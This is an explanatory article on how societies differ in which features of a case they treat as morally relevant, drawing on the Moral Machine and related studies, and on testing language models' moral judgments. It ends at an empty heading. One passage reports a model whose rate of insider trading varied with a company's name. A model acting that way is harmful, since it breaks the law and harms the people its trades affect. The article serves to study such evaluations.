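# Cross-cultural variation in which features people treat as morally relevant

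## What does it mean to treat a feature as morally relevant?

People who judge an act consider some facts about it and ignore others. For example, most want to know whether a person who caused harm meant to, but few ask what colour shirt he was wearing. Research on cross-cultural variation in moral judgment compares which facts about a case change people's judgment of it in different societies, and which facts people think should change it. The evidence ranges from fieldwork in small-scale societies to the Moral Machine, a website where people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.

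Researchers test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by changing a supposedly irrelevant detail of a case and checking that the model's moral judgment stays the same. Someone has to decide which details are irrelevant, and people in different societies may decide differently.

### Features and verdicts

Suppose Maria lends her drill to a man who brings it back broken. The story can vary in whether he dropped it by accident or smashed it in a temper, whether he is her brother or a stranger, and whether the drill is green or red. Each of these is a feature, meaning a fact about the case that someone can change while holding the rest fixed. A verdict is a person's or a model's judgment about the case, for example that the man did wrong, or that he owes Maria a new drill. When a researcher gives the same model two versions of the story that differ in one feature and compares its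 verdicts, the two versions are called a paired case.

Whether a feature matters depends on which judgement the researcher asks for. In *But he's my brother* (Lee and Holyoak, 2019), 327 Americans imagined witnessing a stranger or their own brother commit a clear-cut offence, either a street attack or a driving crime. They rated the act as equally unethical whoever did it, but were less willing to report a brother to the police (an average of 3.44 on a six-point scale, against 4.93 for a stranger). Some participants had rated the act before learning who did it, which could explain the equal ratings, but the ratings were also close in a later experiment in which everyone knew from the start (4.37 for the stranger and 4.22 for the brother, out of 5). Similarly, Maria's neighbours might agree that breaking the drill would be just as careless if her brother had done it, but still think it odd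 for her to send him a bill.

The rest of the case can also determine whether a feature counts for an act, against it, or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls this the holism of reasons. For example, an act's illegality normally counts against it, but may count in its favour when someone is protesting against an intrusive law. Experiments show a similar pattern for kinship. In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) found that people thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative. But when the helper had to choose between the two, people thought worse of someone who chose the stranger. A person's job can matter too. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* describes an experiment in which people approved more of helping a distant relative move into an apartment than of helping a stranger do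 so, but approved less of a professor doing an inconvenient favour for a student when the student was a relative rather than a stranger. A claim that kinship is irrelevant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the case and the judgment being made.

### Revealed and endorsed relevance

A feature has revealed relevance for a group if changing the feature changes the group's verdicts. It has endorsed relevance if the group says, when asked, that the feature should make a difference. A feature often has both. Maria's neighbours will be harsher on the man who smashed the drill in a temper, and will say that they should be. But suppose some neighbours are told that the borrower is foreign and want him to pay in full, while others are told that he is local and let him off. If they all insist that nationality has nothing to do with it, then nationality has revealed relevance for them but not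 endorsed relevance.

Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) measured both in *The motivated use of moral principles*. They first asked 238 students at the University of California, Irvine, which facts about a victim should bear on whether it is acceptable to harm that person for a greater good. The share who thought a feature should count was 8% for the victim's birthday, 10% for weight, 13% each for race and nationality, 20% for gender, 49% for health, 54% for social distance from the person judging, and 62% for age. Endorsed relevance is thus measured as the share of a group who think a feature should count, and even students on one campus split almost evenly on health and social distance.

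The researchers then gave 88 students a dilemma in which someone throws a man in front of a runaway trolley to save 100 people. Half read that the victim was Tyrone Payton, a stereotypically Black American name, and half that he was Chip Ellsworth III, a stereotypically White one. Liberal students were more willing to justify the sacrifice when the victim was Chip, while more conservative students showed no reliable difference. The same pattern appeared among 176 people who read a story about an overloaded lifeboat, although 92% of those asked afterward said they would have answered the same way if the victim had been of another race. Conservatives also showed a bias in a scenario about civilian deaths in the Iraq war, accepting the deaths more readily when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American.

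The samples are small and the key effects of the victim's name are only just statistically significant, so the estimated size of the bias is unreliable. The names also signal more than race, since "Ellsworth III" suggests inherited money, and only 64% of the people the researchers asked guessed that Tyrone was Black. Changing two or three words can change several features at once, which is a recurring problem with paired cases too.

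Another 38 students judged both versions, one after the other. Their two scores correlated at 0.98, and every one of them wrote that race should not count. Liberals who met Tyrone first rejected both sacrifices, while those who met Chip first were more willing to accept both. (The test of that order effect appears to treat each student's two nearly identical scores as separate observations, which would overstate the evidence. The match between the scores does not depend on it.)

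Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, found a similar gap for a very different feature, the outcome of a careless act. In their story, a mother leaves her two-year-old beside a filling bath for five minutes and returns to find him either safe or drowned, depending on the version. Among American participants who read only one version, those who read about the drowning rated the mother's conduct as more wrong, by a little under half a standard deviation. Of those who read both, 89% rated the two mothers' conduct as equally wrong, but only 64% gave them the same punishment. A sizeable minority therefore still treated the outcome as relevant to punishment on reflection.

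Only people who see both versions of a paired case have the chance to apply a principle they are prepared to defend. A language model that receives the two versions in separate conversations is in the same position as people who see only one. Comparing its answers with those of people who saw both holds it to a standard those people would probably not have met if they had seen only one version.

### Relevance and weight

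A feature's weight is how much it changes people's verdicts. Suppose two villages rate the broken drill on a seven-point scale of wrongness. The first rates the accident 2 and the deliberate smashing 6, while the second rates them 4 and 6. Intention is relevant in both villages, but its weight is four points in the first and two in the second. Reporting that the second village "ignores intention" would confuse a difference in weight with a difference in relevance, which is easy to do when a study compares only the size of effects.

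Groups can also disagree about whether a feature counts for or against an action. *Particularism Doesn't Flatten* (2014) calls this the feature's "moral valence", which is negative if the feature counts against the action in that context and positive if it counts in favour. One village may go easier on a brother who breaks the drill than on a stranger, while another is harder on him because he of all people should have taken care. If a single village is evenly split between these views, its average verdict will be the same for brother and stranger, even though everyone there takes kinship into account.

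Asking only for a verdict can also hide the fact that a feature counts. Both villages may say that the borrower must pay, whether or not he meant to do it, because the loss of the drill is enough to settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes contributory principles, under which each feature counts for or against an act and the verdict depends on the balance. An unchanged verdict is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant, since the feature may have counted but not enough to change the verdict.

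### How an invariance test works

In an invariance test, the tester gives a model a case and records its verdict, then changes one feature of the case and records the verdict again. The model passes if the two verdicts match and fails if they differ.

Suppose a model's verdict is that a stranger who borrowed Maria's green drill must replace it. If a tester makes the drill red and the verdict is now that he need not replace it, that would look like a fault to anyone. If the tester instead keeps the drill green and makes the borrower Maria's brother, the verdict may change in the same way, but many people would find that change sensible. In both cases, changing one feature changed the verdict, so the verdicts alone can't show which change is a fault. To call a change a fault, the tester must first judge, on other grounds, that the feature should not matter.

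The rationale for such tests, given in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), is that a model whose answers hold steady is probably tracking the moral structure of a case rather than its surface form. The paper limits the method to fields in which testers can separate relevant features from irrelevant variation. Testers often stipulate which features are irrelevant. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers produced variants with an instruction to change exactly one "morally irrelevant detail", such as the weather or the time of day, and to leave relationships, intentions and outcomes unchanged. Few people would dispute those choices, and tests built on uncontroversial details do catch real faults. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), one model's rate of insider trading went from 0% to 88.7% depending on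 the company's name. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Zhang (2026) shifted models' judgments by over 30% with emotive pictures and stories that had no bearing on the case.

A tester's stipulation that the varied feature is irrelevant is harder to accept when the feature is a person's age, sex, rank or family tie. The tester then needs evidence, and the obvious way to get it is to ask a validation panel, the group whose judgments the tester uses to establish that the feature is irrelevant. The result depends on what the tester asks. If asked directly, the Irvine students would have called race irrelevant by 87 to 13, but a tester who looked only at their verdicts on Chip and Tyrone would have concluded that race was relevant to the liberals among them. The direct question seems the better guide for a test meant to catch bias, because relying on the verdicts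 would excuse a model that shared the panel's lapses.

### When a changed verdict is an inconsistency

A person is inconsistent when their verdicts differ in a way that the principle they endorse does not allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with lying. Someone whose principle is "don't lie" is inconsistent if he applies it to friends but not to strangers. Someone whose principle is "don't lie to your friends" can lie to strangers without being inconsistent, though his principle may well be too partial to be a good one.

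The same applies to the drill. Maria's neighbour contradicts himself by excusing her brother if he believes that anyone who breaks a borrowed tool must replace it, but not if he believes that strangers must replace what they break while families settle such things among themselves. Rai and Holyoak (2011) make a related point about accusations of hypocrisy. The accuser assumes that two cases belong to the same category and deserve the same treatment, but the accused may categorize them differently without making a logical error.

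People's verdicts can also change because they see the facts differently. In another of Lee and Holyoak's experiments, the story left it unclear whether an offence had taken place. People were less inclined to believe that their brother had committed it (2.83 out of 6, against 4.19 for a stranger), and they rated his behaviour as correspondingly less unethical. Kneer and Machery traced much of the effect of outcome to the same source. Readers who knew that an accident had happened put its prior probability at 59%, against 47% among readers who knew that it had not, and so saw more negligence. Beliefs like these may be biased, or they may be fair inferences (Maria has known her brother for thirty years and has never seen him throw anything). Either way, people are applying the same moral principle. A language model's verdict can also change by chance, because many models can answer the same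 question differently on two occasions, so a tester has to repeat each version before drawing any conclusion from a single changed answer.

The charge of inconsistency against the liberal students has some merit, because they themselves rejected race as a consideration, but it applies to them as a group. In some experiments each person saw only one version, so nobody gave two conflicting verdicts. The students who saw both versions made their verdicts agree.

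To make the charge against a model, a tester also needs a principle to hold the model to. The tester could ask the model for its principle and check its verdicts against the answer. An invariance test instead uses the panel's view of what is relevant, and a model that departs from that view fails, whatever principle it was following. This does little harm as long as everyone shares the panel's view.

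Psychologists draw most of their samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Uhlmann and colleagues asked students in California about relevance, and Kneer and Machery recruited online in the United States. Academic work also tends to set personal identity aside. *The Moral Psychology of Raceless Genderless Strangers* notes that ethicists mostly want moral decisions to transcend particular people and places, and it distinguishes between research that controls for a person's identity as noise and research that treats it as a signal. A company that offers one model in Nigeria, Japan and Brazil has to decide whom to ask whether it matters that the man with the drill was Maria's brother. Even the Irvine students split 54 to 46 on whether closeness to a victim should count.

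## What did the Moral Machine find about differences between countries?

Between June 2016 and December 2017, visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million choices on the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving car crashes. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used these choices in *The Moral Machine experiment* to sort 130 countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern.

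The choices are evidence of revealed relevance, because the researchers used the outcomes players clicked on to infer which features had swayed them. An optional survey asked players to set sliders for how much each feature mattered to them. Those answers come closer to endorsed relevance, but the researchers did not analyse them.

### The crash dilemmas

In every Moral Machine dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and it can either stay on course or swerve. Each option kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The twenty possible characters include a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a doctor, a criminal and a cat. Players see a picture of the dilemma and can click a button to read a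 description. They have to pick one of the two outcomes, and researchers dispute whether such a forced choice shows what people think should count.

The dilemmas test nine features. Six concern the characters' species (human or pet), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car stays on course or swerves, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character features and one that is entirely random. The site opened in English and added nine more languages by March 2017.

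A player who spares a group of women might do so because they are women, because they are crossing on green, or because sparing them doesn't require the car to swerve. The site randomly varies the crossing signal and whether the car must swerve, so over millions of dilemmas women cross on red and stand in the car's path as often as men do. If players still spare women more often, the difference must come from the characters' sex. This method differs from comparing paired cases, because with about 26 million possible dilemmas, a player would almost never see two that differ in only one feature.

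### What an AMCE measures

The researchers summarised the influence of each feature with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the chance of being chosen when one feature is switched and all others vary at random. For age, the formula is:

AMCE = Σₓ p(x) × [P(spared | young, x) − P(spared | old, x)]

Here x stands for one combination of all the other features, such as "pedestrians, crossing legally, in the car's path", and p(x) is how often that combination occurs. For each combination, the formula subtracts the chance that players spare an old group from the chance that they spare a young group. It then averages these differences across all combinations.

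Worldwide, the AMCE for age was 0.49, which means that the chance of sparing the young was 49 percentage points higher than the chance of sparing the old. Every dilemma about age put a younger group against an older one, so the two chances add up to 1. The chance of sparing the young was therefore (1 + 0.49) / 2, or about 74.5%, and the chance of sparing the old was about 25.5%. By the same arithmetic, the AMCE of 0.06 for staying on course means that players preferred it to swerving about 53% of the time. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old.

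An AMCE measures a feature's weight, but it also depends on which dilemmas the designers included. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that including an equal number of dilemmas with similar groups on both sides would roughly halve the AMCEs for features such as age and sex. The AMCE for age would fall to about 0.245 even if people's preferences stayed the same.

An AMCE is also an average over people. A value of 0.49 would result if three quarters of players always spared the young and the rest always spared the old, or if every player spared the young three times out of four.

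### How 130 countries became three clusters

The researchers assigned each player to a country by the location of their internet connection, and kept the 130 countries with at least 100 players. They then calculated nine AMCEs for each country and standardised each one by subtracting its average across countries and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries vary. A score of 1 on age means that a country's preference for the young is one standard deviation stronger than average.

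Each country then has nine scores, which can be treated as its position in nine-dimensional space. The researchers measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between countries. Two countries that differ by one standard deviation on one score and match on the other eight are 1 apart, while two that differ by one standard deviation on all nine are 3 apart.

The clustering began with each country in its own cluster. At each step, the computer merged the two clusters that would add least to the variation within clusters when combined, a rule known as Ward's method. Repeating this until only one cluster remained produced a family tree of countries, and the three clusters are its three largest branches.

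The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. Within it, the Scandinavian countries form one smaller branch and the Commonwealth countries form another. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, China, Taiwan and South Korea, but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of most of Latin America, France, and several territories with a history of French rule.

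The cluster names are only a rough guide to which countries each cluster contains. When the researchers cut the same tree into nine groups, Vietnam, Tunisia and Qatar were in a group with the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazil was grouped with Poland and Russia in the Western cluster, and Hungary and Mongolia were grouped with France in the Southern cluster.

The researchers tested whether the nine clusters were meaningful by comparing them with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries into cultural groups such as Confucian, Islamic and Protestant Europe. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster. This was far better than any of 1,000 random groupings, so the clusters reflect something real about the countries, though they only partly match the map. The choice of method also matters. With fewer than ten clusters, a different merging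 rule scored better on one of the two indices the researchers used to judge how well clusters separate.

The clusters differ most clearly on these features:

- **Age and status:** the preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of higher status are weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one.
- **Species:** the Southern cluster has a much weaker preference for humans over pets than the other two.
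- **Sex and fitness:** the Southern cluster has an unusually strong preference for sparing women and for sparing the fit.
- **Staying on course:** the Western cluster has the strongest preference for letting the car continue.

All three clusters have about the same preference for pedestrians over passengers, and for people crossing legally over people crossing illegally.

### How large the differences are

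These comparisons are standardised, so they don't show how far apart countries are in their actual choices. If countries barely vary on a feature, a country can be two standard deviations below average and still make nearly the same choices as the others.

Charts in the supplement plot the 130 countries' AMCEs before standardising, and the charts' scales show the approximate spread. The last column of the table converts the AMCEs into how often players chose the favoured side. A few countries may lie slightly outside the ranges.

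| Preference | Approximate range of country AMCEs | How often players chose the favoured side |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| Legal crossing over illegal | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% |
| Women over men | 0.0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
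| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% |

Countries differ moderately. Across countries, the share of choices that favour the young ranges from roughly seven in ten to eight in ten. The share that favour staying on course varies by about five percentage points, and the share that favour humans over pets varies by about twenty. Standardising gives these last two features the same influence on the clusters, so a gap of a point or two in staying on course can separate countries as much as a gap of several points in favouring humans over pets.

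The site's public results page can exaggerate differences in a similar way. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) describe how the page rescales AMCEs across 117 countries, giving 0 to the country with the weakest preference and 1 to the country with the strongest. On sparing the larger group, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0.00. Japan's score means that its preference was the weakest of the 117, not that people there don't care how many die. If the weakest AMCE is about 0.4 and the strongest about 0.6, players in Japan saved the larger group around 70% of the time, compared with about 77% in the United States.

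### Direction or strength?

Countries in the Moral Machine data almost always prefer the same side and differ only in how strongly. Ng and Kasneci report that all 117 countries on the results page lean toward the larger, younger and higher-status groups. The ranges in the table also stay well above zero for species and legal crossing.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, averaged the unstandardised AMCEs separately for Western and Eastern countries, giving more weight to countries with more responses. Both averages were above zero on all nine features. The gap between East and West was smaller than the gap between older and younger players, or between men and women. The averages could hide a country with the opposite preference, and the comparison leaves out the Southern cluster, which has some of the most unusual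 preferences. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that East and West have fundamentally different views about whom to save.

Countries are most likely to differ in direction on the features whose range starts near zero. Awad and colleagues say that players preferred to spare women in "nearly all countries", which implies at least one exception. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* went further, reporting that Eastern nations had no preference for saving women. A reader might conclude this from a chart of standardised scores, on which the Eastern cluster falls below average. But Kim and colleagues' Eastern average was above zero, so the cluster as a whole is better described as having a weak preference.

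The data don't support the claim that numbers, age or status are relevant in one country and irrelevant in another, because changing any of them changed people's choices in every country with figures. Sex, being a passenger or a pedestrian, and staying on course may have had no detectable effect in a few countries, where the averages are close to zero. But an average of zero could also result from an even split between people with opposite preferences, as in the village divided over whether to go easier on a brother.

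Differences in strength can still lead to different verdicts when features conflict. Suppose a car must hit either one girl or two elderly men. Everyone might agree that youth and numbers both count, but most people in one country could give more weight to youth and spare the girl, while most people in another spare the men. If a researcher then replaced the girl with an elderly woman, the majority verdict would change in the first country but not in the second. Someone who looked only at those verdicts would wrongly conclude that age was relevant only in the first country.

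### What the differences go with

If the differences between countries were only noise, they should be unrelated to anything else about those countries. The researchers tested this with Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Country measure | Moral Machine preference | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
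| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing people crossing legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| GDP per person | Sparing people crossing legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Income inequality (Gini coefficient) | Sparing people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Overall difference from American choices | 0.49 | 72 |

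All seven are statistically significant, and the researchers report that the relationships they had predicted still held when they controlled for several other factors. They suggest that people in countries with weak institutions are more forgiving of jaywalkers because they see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. They also suggest that the preference for sparing the young is weaker in collectivist cultures because of the respect those cultures give to older members of the community.

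The correlations are moderate, and the effects behind them can be small. In a country where the rule of law is one standard deviation stronger, the preference for sparing people who cross legally is on average 3.4 percentage points higher. If that figure is on the AMCE scale, as the accompanying chart suggests, players there would spare the legal side only 1.7 percentage points more often. Cultural distance is measured from answers to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Cultural distance and distance in kilometres together account for about 18% of the variation in how far countries' choices differ from American ones.

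Some of the country measures have problems. The individualism scores, for example, come from a 30-item questionnaire answered largely by IBM employees around the world. The link between a country's inequality and its players' preference for saving high-status people may also partly reflect who played. In the main article, the researchers suggest that living with inequality affects people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms affect both inequality and those preferences. In the supplement, they raise the possibility that well-off people are overrepresented among the players, especially in unequal countries. In that case, a preference for saving executives over homeless people would reflect the players' own status more than the views of the country as a whole.

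### Who played, and how much it matters

The players were volunteers who found the site themselves, often because it had spread online, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave their details, only 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The sample also leaves out people without internet access, who are a much larger share of the population in some countries than in others. Comparing Norway with Nepal may therefore mean comparing a fairly broad group of Norwegians with a narrower group of Nepalis.

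Players like these could make countries look more alike than they are, since young graduates who enjoy thought experiments about self-driving cars may have a lot in common wherever they live. They could also create differences between countries if the site attracted students in one and engineers in another. As the researchers argue, the correlations with culture and institutions suggest that the data aren't just noise. But the correlations can't show that players resemble other people in their country, because the kind of person who plays may vary with a country's wealth or inequality.

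Countries had between 101 and 448,125 players. If 101 players each finished one session, they would answer about 200 dilemmas about sex. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on their country's AMCE for sex would be about ±0.14, nearly half the approximate range across all countries. Some of the most extreme countries may therefore be extreme by chance, and the clustering gives them the same weight as the United States.

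The researchers found similar AMCEs whether a dilemma came early or late in the session, and whichever side of the screen an option appeared on. The AMCEs also changed little when the researchers used only each player's first complete session, before the player had seen a summary of their own choices. Players who read the descriptions showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures, perhaps because some characters are hard to recognise. The three clusters reappeared when the researchers used only choices made from the pictures alone, with small changes mainly among countries with French ties, so differences in language are unlikely to explain the clusters.

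To check whether the make-up of the sample affected the results, the researchers reweighted the American players who had answered the survey to match census data on age, sex, income and education. This left the direction and order of the preferences unchanged, except for the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. The check assumes that, say, a 25-year-old female graduate who played the game thinks like one who didn't. The researchers did not repeat it for the other 129 countries.

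Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as definitive evidence of what a society prefers. They add that the players probably resemble likely early buyers of driverless cars. This makes the results more useful to a car company than to someone who wants to know what people in Nepal in general think.

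## Do forced choices show which features people think should count?

The Moral Machine's forced choices gave players no way to answer that a feature should make no difference. This would have been a problem even if the players had been representative of their countries. Suppose a man has broken two neighbours' drills, one red and one green, and can afford to replace only one. If a survey accepts only "the red one" or "the green one", a slight preference for the colour red could produce a large majority for the red drill, though hardly anyone thinks colour should decide who gets a new one.

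Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accept that the Moral Machine shows how people choose between lives when they have to, but deny that it shows people want cars to treat lives unequally. They imagine a version in which players must choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean the players wanted cars to discriminate by race.

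### Adding a third option

In Bigman and Gray's first study, 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom answered questions about how to program self-driving cars, one feature at a time. The samples roughly matched each country's population in age, sex and ethnicity. About half the participants had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of those with two options chose to save women, while 97.9% of those with three chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for every other feature except the number of people saved.

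Bigman and Gray say that their two-option results closely match the Moral Machine's, but the preferences differ a good deal in size. Players in the Moral Machine spared women between 50% and 65% of the time, depending on the country. This is probably because the groups in a Moral Machine dilemma could also differ in other ways, such as whether they were crossing legally, so players with no strong view about sex could decide based on those differences. The survey question gave people no basis for choosing other than sex, so much of the 87.7% may have come from people who used it only to break a tie.

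The second study tested whether people had picked the third option only because it didn't mention killing. It reworded that option to say the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Among 843 Americans, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. Legal crossing was the exception, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

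In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One made decisions using what Bigman and Gray call structural features, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. This is weaker evidence against counting personal features than it looks, because participants couldn't accept some of those features and reject others. Someone who wanted cars to favor children but was appalled by favoring the rich would have had to reject the second car.

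### The Moral Machine team's reply

The Moral Machine researchers responded in the same journal with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). They point out that players who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it themselves, because each dilemma involved at least two features and they could always decide by another one. If millions of players had done this, the results would have shown no effect of age.

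The same reasoning applies to sex. If 97.9% of players had ignored sex in their choices and the rest had always saved women, players would have spared women about 51% of the time. In many countries the figure was well above that. Unless the players held very different views from Bigman and Gray's participants, a fair number of them must have let sex influence their choices even though they would not have wanted a car to do the same.

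Awad and colleagues also object to the wording of the third option. The first two options specify who will be killed, while the third, "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally", sounds wholly pleasant. They suggest it would be equally accurate to say that the car "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When Bigman and Gray used less positive wording in their second study, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

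That drop makes it hard to quote a single figure for how many people favour equality. But the participants changed as well as the wording, which may explain some of the drop. The first study used broadly representative samples from two countries, while the second used a convenience sample of Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. And for sex, the figure fell only from 97.9% to 92.6%.

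The most useful part of the reply is its analysis of the optional sliders, which players could set after 13 dilemmas. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and its midpoint meant both should count equally. The analysis covers 585,531 players who moved at least one slider.

On species, number, age and legal crossing, players' answers clearly leaned the same way as their choices in the dilemmas. On sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, the most common answer was equality, which fits the weak preferences players had shown in the dilemmas. The one clear mismatch was on social status, where players had tended to save people of higher status, but their most common answer on the slider was that status should make no difference. Awad and colleagues read this as an implicit bias that the players would probably not want anyone to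 act on.

Each slider started at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the choices they had just made. A player who had saved the young would find the age slider already set towards the young, and might leave it near there. The researchers repeated the analysis for each slider with only the players who had moved it, and found the same pattern. This reduces the concern, but a player who moved a slider only slightly would still have been influenced by where it started. The starting positions make the result on age less convincing but the result on status more so, because players had to move the status slider away from their own earlier choices to reach the midpoint.

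### What equal treatment requires

If a car must hit one of two people, an instruction to treat them equally is too vague to follow. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want the car to be impartial, meaning that certain facts about the victims don't influence its decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for choosing a victim but doesn't pick one, so the car also needs a decision rule. For example, it could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. Staying on course gives the two people unequal chances, since it kills whoever is in the way, but it is impartial between a man and a woman because their sex doesn't affect the decision.

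Paulo and colleagues offered 102 people recruited online these three rules instead of the vague promise of equal treatment. Every participant judged dilemmas about a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Averaged over the rules, 89.5% of answers were impartial on gender, 73.5% on status and only 41.2% on age. Participants also chose the impartial option more often when it meant staying on course (76.1%) than when it meant a random choice (67.0%) or alternating (61.1%).

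The table sets these answers beside the earlier ones. Percentages are the share of answers in favour of ignoring the feature.

| Feature | "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray, study 1) | Ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray, study 2) | A concrete impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | Moral Machine sliders (Awad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.9% | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equality most common |
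| Social status | Most common answer | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equality most common |
| Fitness | Most common answer | 88.8% | Not asked | Equality most common |
| Age | 77.3% | 61.1% | 41.2% | Leaned towards the young |
| Legal crossing | Most common answer | At most 46.9% | Not asked | Leaned towards legal crossing |

The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Results from all four methods indicate that people think sex should not count, and they show little support for counting status. The answers on age depend heavily on the question. The 41.2% figure is imprecise because it comes from 102 participants, and some of them may have kept the car on course because they dislike making it swerve into anyone, whatever they thought about age. Still, support for ignoring age falls each time the wording makes the consequences clearer.

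The number of victims had one of the strongest effects in the Moral Machine, but fewer people choose to save the larger group when they have an option that ignores numbers. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, report that about 40% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment over saving the larger group. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, offered a random draw instead. In a German laboratory, students who had earned money on a tedious task decided whether one person or two others should lose their earnings, or left it to the draw. In groups of only about 50 deciders each, 34.6% chose the draw when the question was hypothetical and 46% when the money was real. Among 389 Americans, 30.6% wanted a car to choose at random between killing one pedestrian and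 killing two.

People can prefer a draw even when they think the features are relevant. Bodenschatz and colleagues also asked 372 Americans about two patients who both needed the same specialist. One was 50 years old with a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85% chance. Just over half chose the draw. Some of them may have thought that neither age nor survival chances should count, while others may have thought that both counted and roughly cancelled out.

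### Which answer should a validation panel give?

The three-option questions, like the sliders, measure endorsed relevance, while the dilemmas measure revealed relevance. The dilemmas also show how much weight a feature has when it conflicts with others, which questions about one feature at a time can't show. Bigman and Gray's two-option questions fall between these types, because respondents say directly what cars should do but have no way to answer that a feature is irrelevant.

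A tester should ask a validation panel which features they think should count. On social status, for example, a tester who relied on the dilemmas would excuse a model that saved executives ahead of homeless people, even though the players mostly did not endorse that preference on the sliders.

Some researchers nevertheless use the forced choices as a standard for language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a model's alignment by the distance between its nine AMCEs and those of the human players. A model that ignored status would therefore count as less aligned than an otherwise identical model that shared the players' bias. Ng and Kasneci audit robots run by language models, using the Moral Machine's country scores for status, number and age as reference profiles.

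Asking people directly which features should count can also mislead. In *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) had people in several countries rate a driver's decisions in a crash. Some read that the driver was human and others that it was an AI, and on average the ratings showed no bias against the AI. But people did show a bias when asked directly whether AI drivers should be allowed to make ethical decisions. By comparing versions of that question, the researchers concluded that the answers partly reflected what people thought society wanted. Similarly, someone who says sex should not count may be reporting a public norm they don't personally hold.

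Direct questions can also differ in what they ask people to judge. In *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, slightly more of the 330 respondents preferred machines to follow ethical rules than to choose at random, yet respondents rated random choice as the most just. Nearly all the car studies ask how to program a machine, and a person might think a child's death worse than an old man's without wanting a manufacturer to build that judgment into software. Bigman and Gray cite evidence that people would rather machines did not make important ethical decisions. So a panel's view of what a car should ignore is poor evidence of what a language model should ignore when someone asks it whether a doctor was right to treat the younger patient first.

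A tester has good grounds for assuming that American and British panels consider sex irrelevant to how vehicles should be programmed to act in a crash. Age is closer to a contested feature, one that some panels judge relevant to a case and others judge irrelevant. Panels' answers about age vary even when the panels don't come from distant cultures.

### Equal treatment outside the West

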